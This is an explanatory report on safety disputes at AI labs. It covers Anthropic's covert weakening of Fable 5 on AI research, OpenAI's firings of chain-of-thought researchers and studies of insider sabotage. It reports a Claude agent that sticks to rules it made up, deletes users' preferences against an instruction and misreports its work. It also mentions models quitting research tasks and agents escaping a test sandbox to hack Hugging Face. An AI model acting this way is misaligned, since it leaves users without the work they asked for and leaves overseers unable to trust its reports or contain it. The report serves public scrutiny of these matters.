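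Two former employees told The Verge in February 2026 that xAI neglected safety, according to Liberal.gr, a Greek news site. One said that Musk was trying to make the model more "unhinged" because he regarded safety as a form of censorship. If that is true, an employee who loosened Grok's restraints might be closer to Musk's wishes than xAI's published values suggest. In June 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026) reported a further accusation, which remains unproven. If the engineer is right, xAI punished the kind of open objection that might have stopped a bad change before it reached users.

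## Claude Fable 5: a safety limit hidden from the user

xAI said that nobody with authority had approved the changes to Grok. In June 2026 Anthropic approved a change to its chatbot Claude and described it in print, but users could not tell when it was affecting them. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, gave deliberately weaker help with some kinds of AI research. Critics called this "secret sabotage", and within two days Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limit visible.

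### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic released one new model in two forms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a 319-page safety document, explains that Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners, while Fable 5 was for everyone and had extra *classifiers*, programs that check requests for dangerous subjects. If a classifier detected a risky cybersecurity, biology or chemistry request, or an attempt at *distillation* (training another model on Claude's answers), an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice about the switch.

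Under the limit on AI research, Fable 5 would instead answer the request itself, but less well. The limit applied to "requests targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the systems that feed a model most of its training text), the infrastructure that spreads training over many chips, and the design of those chips. Anthropic originally wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026), but has since rewritten the passage.

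thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a newsletter analysis, reproduces Anthropic's list of methods. *Prompt modification* changes the text that the model receives. *Steering vectors* are patterns of numbers that engineers add to a model's internal activity as it works, to push its answers in some direction. *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* retrains a small set of numbers instead of the whole model. With any of these, the user would get a fluent answer from the model they had chosen, without any notice.

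Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations received nearly all the weakened answers and used Claude about as much as the average customer, the limit would affect at least 30% of their requests. The share would be lower if they used it more heavily, as AI developers probably do. Outsiders had no way to check these figures.

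Anthropic said it set the limit because it feared speeding up AI development as a whole, and in particular helping other companies build systems as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, and it argued that a technical limit would also restrain the people most willing to break those terms. The limit was a precaution against a danger that Anthropic had not yet measured at full scale. In the same document, it judged that the new model was not close to replacing its own researchers and that AI had not yet produced a sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

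### Backlash and reversal

The objections began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that they came from both open-source researchers, who often criticise Anthropic, and safety experts, who usually side with it. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled that he could lose access to the best tools "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy would greatly strengthen the argument that companies exaggerate AI's dangers to justify monopoly. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* added that researchers worried they had paid for a model that had not done what they expected.

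Anthropic then told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the details. Requests that triggered the classifier would now go to Opus 4.8, and users would be notified every time, as with biology and cybersecurity requests. Programmers who connected their own software to Claude would get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic revised the system card to match on 11 June.

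The company stopped hiding the limit but kept it in place. Willison welcomed the change but thought dropping this category of refusals altogether would have been much better.

### The case for hiding it

When a block is visible, people know that a filter has caught them. They can reword the request and try again, and a program can do this thousands of times, keeping whatever wording gets furthest. A hidden limit gives them much less information, because they only see an answer that may be somewhat worse than the model's best. If they have never seen its best work on that kind of problem, they have little to compare the answer with.

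Anthropic explained hiding the limit mostly in terms of speed and accuracy. People can probe visible safeguards, so the company has to make them robust, which takes time. It could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly "with very few false positives" (harmless requests that a classifier catches by mistake). A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers. Making the safeguard visible therefore had a real downside, partly for people doing harmless work.

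These advantages are substantial if the danger is as serious as Anthropic fears. A company has good reason to withhold its model's help if it believes that help could let a careless competitor build something dangerous. Customers who have agreed not to build competing models have little reason to complain about poor help in building one. Anthropic also chose to disclose the limit, so customers who read about it could take their work elsewhere.

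It is harder to explain why Anthropic didn't hide its other limits. It feared that Fable 5 might help people make biological weapons or break into computers, and if hiding a limit makes it much harder to evade, Anthropic had an obvious reason to hide those limits as well. Its explanation suggests instead that it hid the limit on AI research because a visible one would have taken longer to get right.

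### The case against

A hidden limit gives users reason to doubt even the answers it doesn't affect. Suppose that one answer in ten is poor for ordinary reasons, and that every weakened answer is poor. If the limit affects 0.03% of a user's requests, the chance that a given poor answer results from it is only about 0.3%. If it affects 30% of them, as it might in an AI company, the chance is about 81%. Most users would therefore be wrong to suspect Anthropic of weakening a poor answer, though a few would be right. A researcher who didn't know which requests the classifier flagged couldn't tell which group she was in. If the limit were visible, she could at least rule it out whenever no notice appeared.

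She might also draw false conclusions from her experiments. A method for making models safer could look useless because Fable 5 had written mediocre code to test it. Safety researchers often train models or change how others train them, which is close to the work the classifiers were meant to detect. Anthropic expected no effect on the vast majority of AI research, but a careful safety researcher would still have had reason to avoid the best model on the market.

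Hiding the limit also prevents complaints that might lead the company to correct it. When a visible filter blocks harmless work, users complain, and the company can adjust it. Customers can use what Hirschman called "voice", complaining to the company, only if they notice that a product has got worse. Users who don't know that a classifier has flagged their work can't report the mistake, and they couldn't easily tell if the company later widened the limit to cover more subjects.

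Anthropic also stood to gain commercially. Goldman reported that the company had confidentially filed for an IPO just over a week before the release. The revised card calls the first version of the limit "competitive use safeguards". Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier AI research while weakening it for everyone else. He thought this would advance the technology anyway and leave more of the power with one company.

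None of this proves that the safety reason was insincere, since a company that wanted to slow its rivals for safety's sake would also profit from doing so. The visible limit hinders competitors too, so most of the commercial objection applies to the restriction itself and not to the secrecy. But secrecy may keep rivals using and paying for the model longer, because a plausible but weak answer gives them less reason to switch to another company's model than a refusal would.

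### Was it sabotage?

Anthropic owned the model and had approved the limit, so no rogue faction was responsible. Whether the limit was sabotage depends on the model's stated aims, which were not entirely consistent. Anthropic wrote that Claude would "still respond helpfully" to the affected requests, but the same passage described how the limit would make that help less effective. It is still difficult to accuse the company of betraying its declared purpose, because it had announced the restriction.

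The secrecy also matters under Banerjee and Aarne's stricter standard of integrity. Anthropic disclosed that the limit existed but hid each use of it. Readers of that part of the card knew that Fable 5 was weakening some users' answers, but they could not find out whether it was weakening theirs. "Sabotage" comes much closer to describing what happened to a researcher whose harmless request the classifier caught by mistake, and who could not have known she was getting worse help, than what happened to a customer who was knowingly breaking the terms of service, for whom the word is too strong.

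The system card shows why AI safety researchers found this alarming. It lists undermining research at other AI developers among the risks posed by a *misaligned* Claude, meaning one that pursued aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic imposed its limit deliberately, and the limit was far milder than that scenario. But a user who quietly gets worse help has no good way to tell whether Anthropic or the model is responsible.

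### Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). The limits on biology and cybersecurity are still visible, and older models still answer the blocked requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's early testing these limits blocked about 55% fewer requests than in Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the protection is just as strong. If so, much of the reduction came from no longer blocking harmless requests, and visible limits need not be as clumsy as the company feared in June.

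For AI research, Anthropic tried another method, using training to limit some abilities that could speed up AI development, according to Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*, a Romanian account of a TechCrunch report. The company's documentation for the model says ordinary coding is unaffected.

A limit built in by training is part of the model, so it doesn't need a classifier to pick out individual requests. Outsiders can study it more easily than the June limit, because they can test a permanent weakness repeatedly and compare the results with other models. But a user who gets a poor answer still isn't told why. If the training taught the model to hold back certain skills, rather than leaving it without them, the limit would be much closer to what Anthropic had apologised for.

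Even visible safeguards make a model hard to measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about Fable 5 from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that testing the model without its classifiers measures a version the public can't use, while testing it with them measures a system that Anthropic can adjust at any time. A fixed limit within the model itself avoids the second problem, unless Anthropic replaces the model without telling anyone.

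The safety reason had also grown stronger since June. According to Denar's Macedonian news report *Anthropic шокираше*, the independent AI evaluator METR had reported, with many uncertainties, that Anthropic's internal models were roughly doubling the company's pace of AI progress. If this is right, help with AI research had become considerably more valuable, both to a careless developer and to Anthropic's competitors.

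### The accusations of November 2026

In late November, users began to claim that Claude was sabotaging their work. Among the most prominent was Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder whose LinkedIn profile lists contract work for Anthropic. Punto Informatico's *Claude sabota il lavoro degli utenti?* reports his claim that Claude models worked against AI researchers at every step and, when confronted, admitted mistakes without explaining them. He wrote an add-on called "DoNotSabotage" to keep his work away from Claude.

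Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes a comparison posted by a developer known as Astropulse. He had used Claude to help build a model that draws pixel art, and after 24,000 training steps it was still producing broken images. A model he built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon was producing clean ones after 4,000. He said that Claude had ignored his instructions and built something different from what it had described. The comparison covers only two projects, and training runs fail for many ordinary reasons.

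TechCrunch reported that Edwin Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) carried the denial on 29 November. Arbus said some critics were relying on the outdated system card for Fable 5. According to El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos*, he accepted that Anthropic had limited Fable 5.2's abilities in AI research but said this was different from silently damaging people's work.

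He also acknowledged that Anthropic had weakened some answers in Fable 5's first two days, and called this a mistake that the company had quickly corrected. Anthropic's June statement makes clear that it chose the hidden limit deliberately, so Clubic's *Claude saboterait-il volontairement certaines tâches ?* is too kind to the company when it describes the weakened answers as a technical problem.

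Arbus offered excessive caution as an alternative explanation. He said that on long tasks, Claude could become too attached to rules it had made up for itself. Anthropic had seen this in its own work, notably with Claude Opus 5.5, and in models without the new training limits. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of the research tests in its system card. Quitting that often could also easily look like sabotage, though the figure doesn't show why the model quit.

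The most detailed complaint came from Jake Kozloski, the chief executive of the matchmaking company Keeper, who asked Gemini to check whether Claude had sabotaged his code. The answer was yes, but the question was leading. Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, made a similar point about Claude's apologies. In a post that Punto Informatico summarises, he wrote that a model will nearly always apologise after a long and disappointing session, even if its original choice was right.

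Kozloski then published better evidence, including extracts from Claude's work logs and a timeline that Gemini had summarised. By his account, as relayed by Freedom Bunker, Keeper's staff told Claude in October to keep every preference about looks that members had listed, including skin tone, unless it made the matching less accurate. Claude agreed. An hour later one of its helper agents, which handle parts of a larger task, labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside, and another soon did the same with skin tone. Two days later Claude assured an engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay. Within hours its review agent concluded that a person should decide whether to keep them, but the agent fixing the code deleted them anyway. Claude reported that it had fixed "two real problems".

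Keeper calculated that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. If the logs are accurate, Claude broke a direct instruction and misled its users about what it had done, which is a serious failure whatever the cause. But the logs fit Arbus's explanation better than a plot by Anthropic. Keeper is a dating service, not a rival AI laboratory, and the code records list Opus 5.5 as co-author, not Fable 5.2. The rule also discarded preferences about features that Keeper's model didn't track, such as freckles, which looks more like a mistake in writing the rule than a plan. There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic wanted this result.

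Breunig still thought Anthropic had lost credibility with people working at the forefront of AI development. The hidden limit in June gave them some reason for distrust, because Anthropic had shown that it was able and willing to weaken answers without telling the user.

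## OpenAI: disputes over safety that led to departures and dismissals

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, where people have argued about the company's safety mission for most of its existence. Since 2020, dissenters there have resigned, founded a competitor, voted out the chief executive and signed public letters. No public evidence shows that any of them tampered with a model, so OpenAI is a useful comparison with the cases of sabotage.

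The lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think that no dissenter tampered with anything, since sabotaged training is hard to recognise and a company that discovered it might well keep quiet, as ByteDance did until a rumour spread. If there was a 20% chance beforehand that some dissenter would tamper with something, and half of all such acts would have become public by now, hearing of none lowers the chance to about 11%. If only one act in ten would have become public, the chance falls to about 18%.

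### The charter and the nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. Sam Altman, its chief executive, testified in May 2026 that its founders didn't want any one person to control *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches people in every subject (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). In its 2018 charter, OpenAI stated that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised that if a project with similar values and enough concern for safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

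OpenAI later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control. According to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, Microsoft invested billions without a direct say in governance. On paper, a few directors with no duty to make money for investors could overrule or dismiss the management. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors.

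The charter doesn't specify how much computing power safety research should get or how long to test a model before release. OpenAI predicts in it that the company will publish less of its research for safety and security reasons, but also that sharing safety research will become more important. A manager who wants to keep a model's design secret and a researcher who wants to discuss its dangers with outsiders can both cite that passage in their support.

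Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had betrayed its charitable mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Former directors and executives testified under oath, so there is better evidence about OpenAI's disputes than about most companies'. But Musk owns a competitor, and some witnesses had interests of their own.

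### The split that produced Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020, and several colleagues followed within months. Seven former OpenAI leaders formed Anthropic, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied the common claim that they left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and said that arguing with somebody else's vision was unproductive when you could pursue your own with people you trusted.

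Some of this group had helped build GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, so they had the access and skill a saboteur would need. They also had an unusually good alternative, because investors were willing to fund a new laboratory.

OpenAI lost some of its most safety-conscious people, as Hirschman's account of easy exit would predict. But their departure created a competitor, Anthropic, that could put pressure on OpenAI from outside. In September 2026, after Anthropic promised outside evaluators broad access to its systems, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The split also hurt safety by giving OpenAI another company to race against.

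### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, alleging that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board gave the public no examples, and much of the detail came out only at Musk's trial.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, testified that he had spent months gathering evidence about Altman and confirmed that he had written a memo to the board. Helen Toner, a director, said in video testimony that Sutskever's approach was a starting point for the decision. She attributed the decision to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause.

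The most serious testimony about safety came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). If Murati is right, the chief executive misled her about one of the company's safeguards, which comes closer to working against OpenAI's stated aims than anything his critics are known to have done.

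Murati now runs a competing company, but she is hard to dismiss as an enemy of Altman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported that she also testified that she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors to justify themselves, because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart. Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. The jury's verdict on Musk's claims doesn't settle whether Altman misled his colleagues.

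The directors had planned the dismissal in secret, but they had the authority to make it, announced it at once and did not interfere with the models. The staff then overturned it. About 95% of them signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. They could credibly threaten to leave because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and many stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares. Altman returned within five days. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their board seats, and Sutskever said he regretted his part.

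At OpenAI, the threat of exit defeated the directors whose job was to guard the mission, whereas Hirschman expected such threats to help critics of an organisation's decline. In March 2024 an outside investigation found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". But Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

### The superalignment team

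In July 2023, a few months before the board crisis, OpenAI set up a *superalignment* team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways to control AI much more intelligent than people. According to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, a Romanian report based on CNBC's, OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years.

In its original announcement, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date", not a fifth of everything it would have later. The difference is large for a fast-growing company. If OpenAI's supply doubled every year, a fifth of the first year's supply, provided each year, would come to only about 5% of the total over four years.

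Leike and Sutskever announced their departures within hours of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team the same week and said it would integrate the team's work across its research. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the share of compute it was promised.

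Leike's grievance was much like the one ByteDance attributed to its intern. He could cite a promise and probably had far more access than the intern did, but he resigned and explained why in public. However, an intern has much less to gain from a public resignation than a well-known scientist like Leike, who soon had a job at Anthropic.

Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. Two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, had reportedly been fired that April for leaking information. Aschenbrenner says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also claims OpenAI used the leak as a pretext to fire him for taking security concerns to the board.

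### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026. All three had worked on keeping a model's reasoning visible. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and engineers can check this text for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper that urged companies to preserve this ability, and Wang was a co-author.

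The subject became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine some of its records, with Korbak as its technical contact for the investigation. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, to help read the logs.

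The fullest account is in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article. Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide more of a model's reasoning. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and then helped write a similar one, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

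On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team called in the three researchers and others, told them Greenblatt was the suspected leaker, and asked to see their Signal messages. Some of them had set their chats with him to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

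Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him one reason, the way he had communicated with METR, but no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. Balesni says his managers told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Scripps News reported that he believes OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

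Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had opened an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she says OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and never acted on her request to revoke it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

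OpenAI says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company told NPR that they had broken its rules more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside group. OpenAI said that using Signal was against the rules but wasn't the sole reason for the dismissals. It denies ever firing anyone for raising concerns.

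Neither account is proven. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information it claims the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't check the claim. Privacy and trade secrecy might explain its silence. METR, which might know more, declined to comment. The disappearing messages count slightly against the researchers, though Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Because the messages disappeared, the researchers also lack a record that might have cleared them.

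The three fired researchers' letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees describes rules that were still taking shape during an unprecedented investigation. If so, they could have broken a policy without knowing it. They may also have broken a clear rule and been punished more harshly because they had been troublesome. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary sympathetic to them, Zvi concedes that the public evidence is consistent with anything from a pretext to a breach that left OpenAI no choice but to fire them.

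OpenAI's wish to keep the design secret doesn't prove that it was hostile to safety. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called The Information's report "confused" but worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that people can't monitor. A leaked design could encourage such a race. Because of the risk of leaks, Anthropic also tells its staff not to share model architectures with METR, even though it has promised METR "employee-like access".

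Neither side says the three altered a model or any code. Even OpenAI's account describes a dispute about confidentiality and does not support calling them saboteurs.

### What happened next

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to go ahead with its plan for outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and explain how staff may work with external safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. Wang replied, "Let's see how that pans out."

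On 16 November OpenAI announced that four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, would become "embedded assessors". Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but the new terms give them much less. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told NPR that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

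Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI has refused to confirm something. That is a safeguard against censorship, but it doesn't help an employee who wants to speak without the company knowing. OpenAI says that it expects to deepen such arrangements and that there are no standards for them yet.

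In a letter on 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and requested answers by 13 November. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the letter, two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

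The same day, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers who know what went wrong have an advantage in designing such a monitor, but the result suggests that the two employees had a point. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack, blaming a culture that puts growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that every major AI company has faced the same problem.

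### What staff may say, and to whom

In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and had threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he gave up his equity to stay free to criticise the company. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

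In June 2024 thirteen people, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies to abandon non-disparagement terms, tolerate open criticism and give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public with their concerns after those channels failed, even if doing so revealed confidential information. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was too narrow because it mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal.

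California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, closes part of this gap. It protects employees of the most advanced AI developers whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that it poses a specific and substantial danger through a *catastrophic risk*. This means, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

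SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. It doesn't mention journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Wang, Korbak and Balesni might well count as covered employees, but the law would be more likely to protect their arguments inside OpenAI than their conversations with Greenblatt. Even the internal arguments might not qualify, since a warning that future models will be harder to monitor may be too general to count as a report of a specific danger.

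The law would matter most if a case like theirs reached court. The employee would first have to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. To meet that standard, OpenAI would have to provide much more than it has in its public statements.

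The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It is broader than SB 53 in some ways. It protects contractors, trainees and former staff as well as employees, and lets people go straight to a regulator. It also protects public disclosure, but only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public or a regulator's failure to act. But the AI Act doesn't require a model to have readable reasoning, so someone who reported that a model had lost this might have no breach to cite. National courts in the EU enforce the directive, and it is unclear how much they could do for an employee fired in San Francisco.

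Signing a letter with many colleagues offers a different kind of protection, because a company can't easily dismiss everyone. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, staff at the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Wang, who coined the term "pacing", said she and 1,385 others had signed it, and guessed this was 8 to 10% of employees at those companies. Because so many people signed, signing alone is unlikely to explain why OpenAI fired her.

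Amodei and Altman both endorsed the idea in September. By then Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned and warned publicly that AI might wipe out humanity. He said METR's report on the attack had shaken him. Open dissent did influence what the companies' leaders said, but it took a serious accident, an outside investigation, a mass petition and a resignation.

### Does punishing dissent make sabotage more likely?

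People who think their employer is doing something dangerous can argue, leave, keep quiet or act in secret. If the company punishes those who argue, some will turn to the other options. Most people who give up arguing have easier and safer options than sabotage, particularly AI researchers, whom other laboratories are eager to hire, so a company that fires its critics will not necessarily get saboteurs.

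The evidence from OpenAI mostly suggests that employees left or kept quiet. Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He has an interest in saying so, but the six anonymous signatures in 2024 suggest that he did not invent this fear of the company. If an employee did leak the design of Astra, that would be covert, but not sabotage. The story appeared a month before the October dismissals, so the dismissals can't have caused it. The 2024 firings might have made a leaker more secretive, but there is no evidence that they did.

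The known saboteurs don't fit the theory very well either. The companies that Marak Squires complained about ignored him rather than punishing him, and Brandon Nozaki Miller was protesting a war. There is no sign that ByteDance had punished its intern for raising a grievance.

A proper test would compare organisations that punish critics with similar ones that don't, and count the sabotage in each. That would be hard, because less of the sabotage would become known where people are afraid to speak.

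A stronger argument for protecting dissent is that colleagues are among the people most likely to notice a suspicious change, and they have to be willing to report it. If five colleagues each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a change and reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 17%. If fear halves each person's chance to 15%, the chance that the change goes unreported rises to about 44%, even if dismissals create no new saboteurs.

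## What studies of insider sabotage say about causes and warning signs

Most research on insider sabotage concerns angry employees, many of whom attacked after losing their jobs. Dismissal is much more prominent in this research than in the cases of Marak Squires or Brandon Nozaki Miller. The researchers usually started with people who had already been caught, so it is hard to distinguish causes and warning signs from things that are common in any workplace.

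### The Secret Service and CERT study

The best-known study is *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), a joint project of the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. It covers 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002 in which current or former staff or contractors used computers to harm an American organisation or someone in it. The researchers found the cases in news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and left out insiders who mainly wanted money or information. All the victims were in sectors the government considers critical infrastructure, and 63% were in information and telecommunications.

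In each case, the researchers worked backward from the damage to the moment the insider first had the idea. They read investigative and court records and interviewed people from 25 companies and 39 police or prosecuting agencies, but only one insider.

| Finding | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A particular event or series of events triggered the attack | 92% |
| The insider wanted revenge, at least in part | 84% |
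| The insider's earlier behaviour had worried someone or seemed inappropriate | 80% |
| The insider planned the harm in advance | 62% |
| The insider no longer worked for the organisation | 59% |
| The insider still had authorised access | 43% |
| Somebody else knew about the insider's plans or activities | 31% |

The triggers for sabotage included losing a job (47%), a dispute with an employer (20%) and a demotion or transfer (13%). In one case, a system administrator at a defence manufacturer resented his shrinking role. He moved the software that ran the factory onto a single server and bullied a colleague into giving him the only backup tapes. After the company fired him for abusing his coworkers, a *logic bomb*, hidden code that runs at a set time or after a set event, deleted the last copy of the software. The company put its losses at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

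About nine in ten of the insiders had received administrator rights or other special access when they were hired. In 26% of cases, the employer had not shut off a departing insider's access. In another 31%, the employer had shut it off, but the insider got in anyway. Insiders across the study commonly used a colleague's password, a shared account or a secret account set up earlier. One former employee exploited a weakness that he had reported to managers, who never fixed it.

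Most of these attacks were discovered because a system failed or its data looked wrong, and people outside the security staff, including customers, noticed 71% of them. A change that leaves a system apparently working, as the replacement of Juniper's Q did, would be much less likely to appear in such a study. The study is also a poor guide to disputes over a project's purpose, because only 12% of the insiders, or about six people, acted partly out of dissatisfaction with company policies. Members of a faction that believes it is rescuing a project have reason to keep their jobs and access and to avoid breaking anything.

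Keeney and colleagues warned that their cases might not be representative, since organisations are often reluctant to report an insider even to the police.

### From grievance to attack

In *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, CERT researchers Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) went back to the 30 cases with the fullest files to try to work out how such cases develop. In their model, an employee comes to expect something, such as a bonus or a free hand with the computer network, and lax managers let the expectation grow. Then something thwarts it, such as a new supervisor who starts enforcing the rules. The employee becomes resentful and quarrels with colleagues or turns up late, and managers punish him. The punishment may stop the bad behaviour, or it may deepen the resentment and lead to worse behaviour.

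The model also includes what Moore and colleagues call the "trust trap". Managers who trust their staff tend to monitor them less. They then discover fewer problems, which seems to confirm their trust, so they monitor even less.

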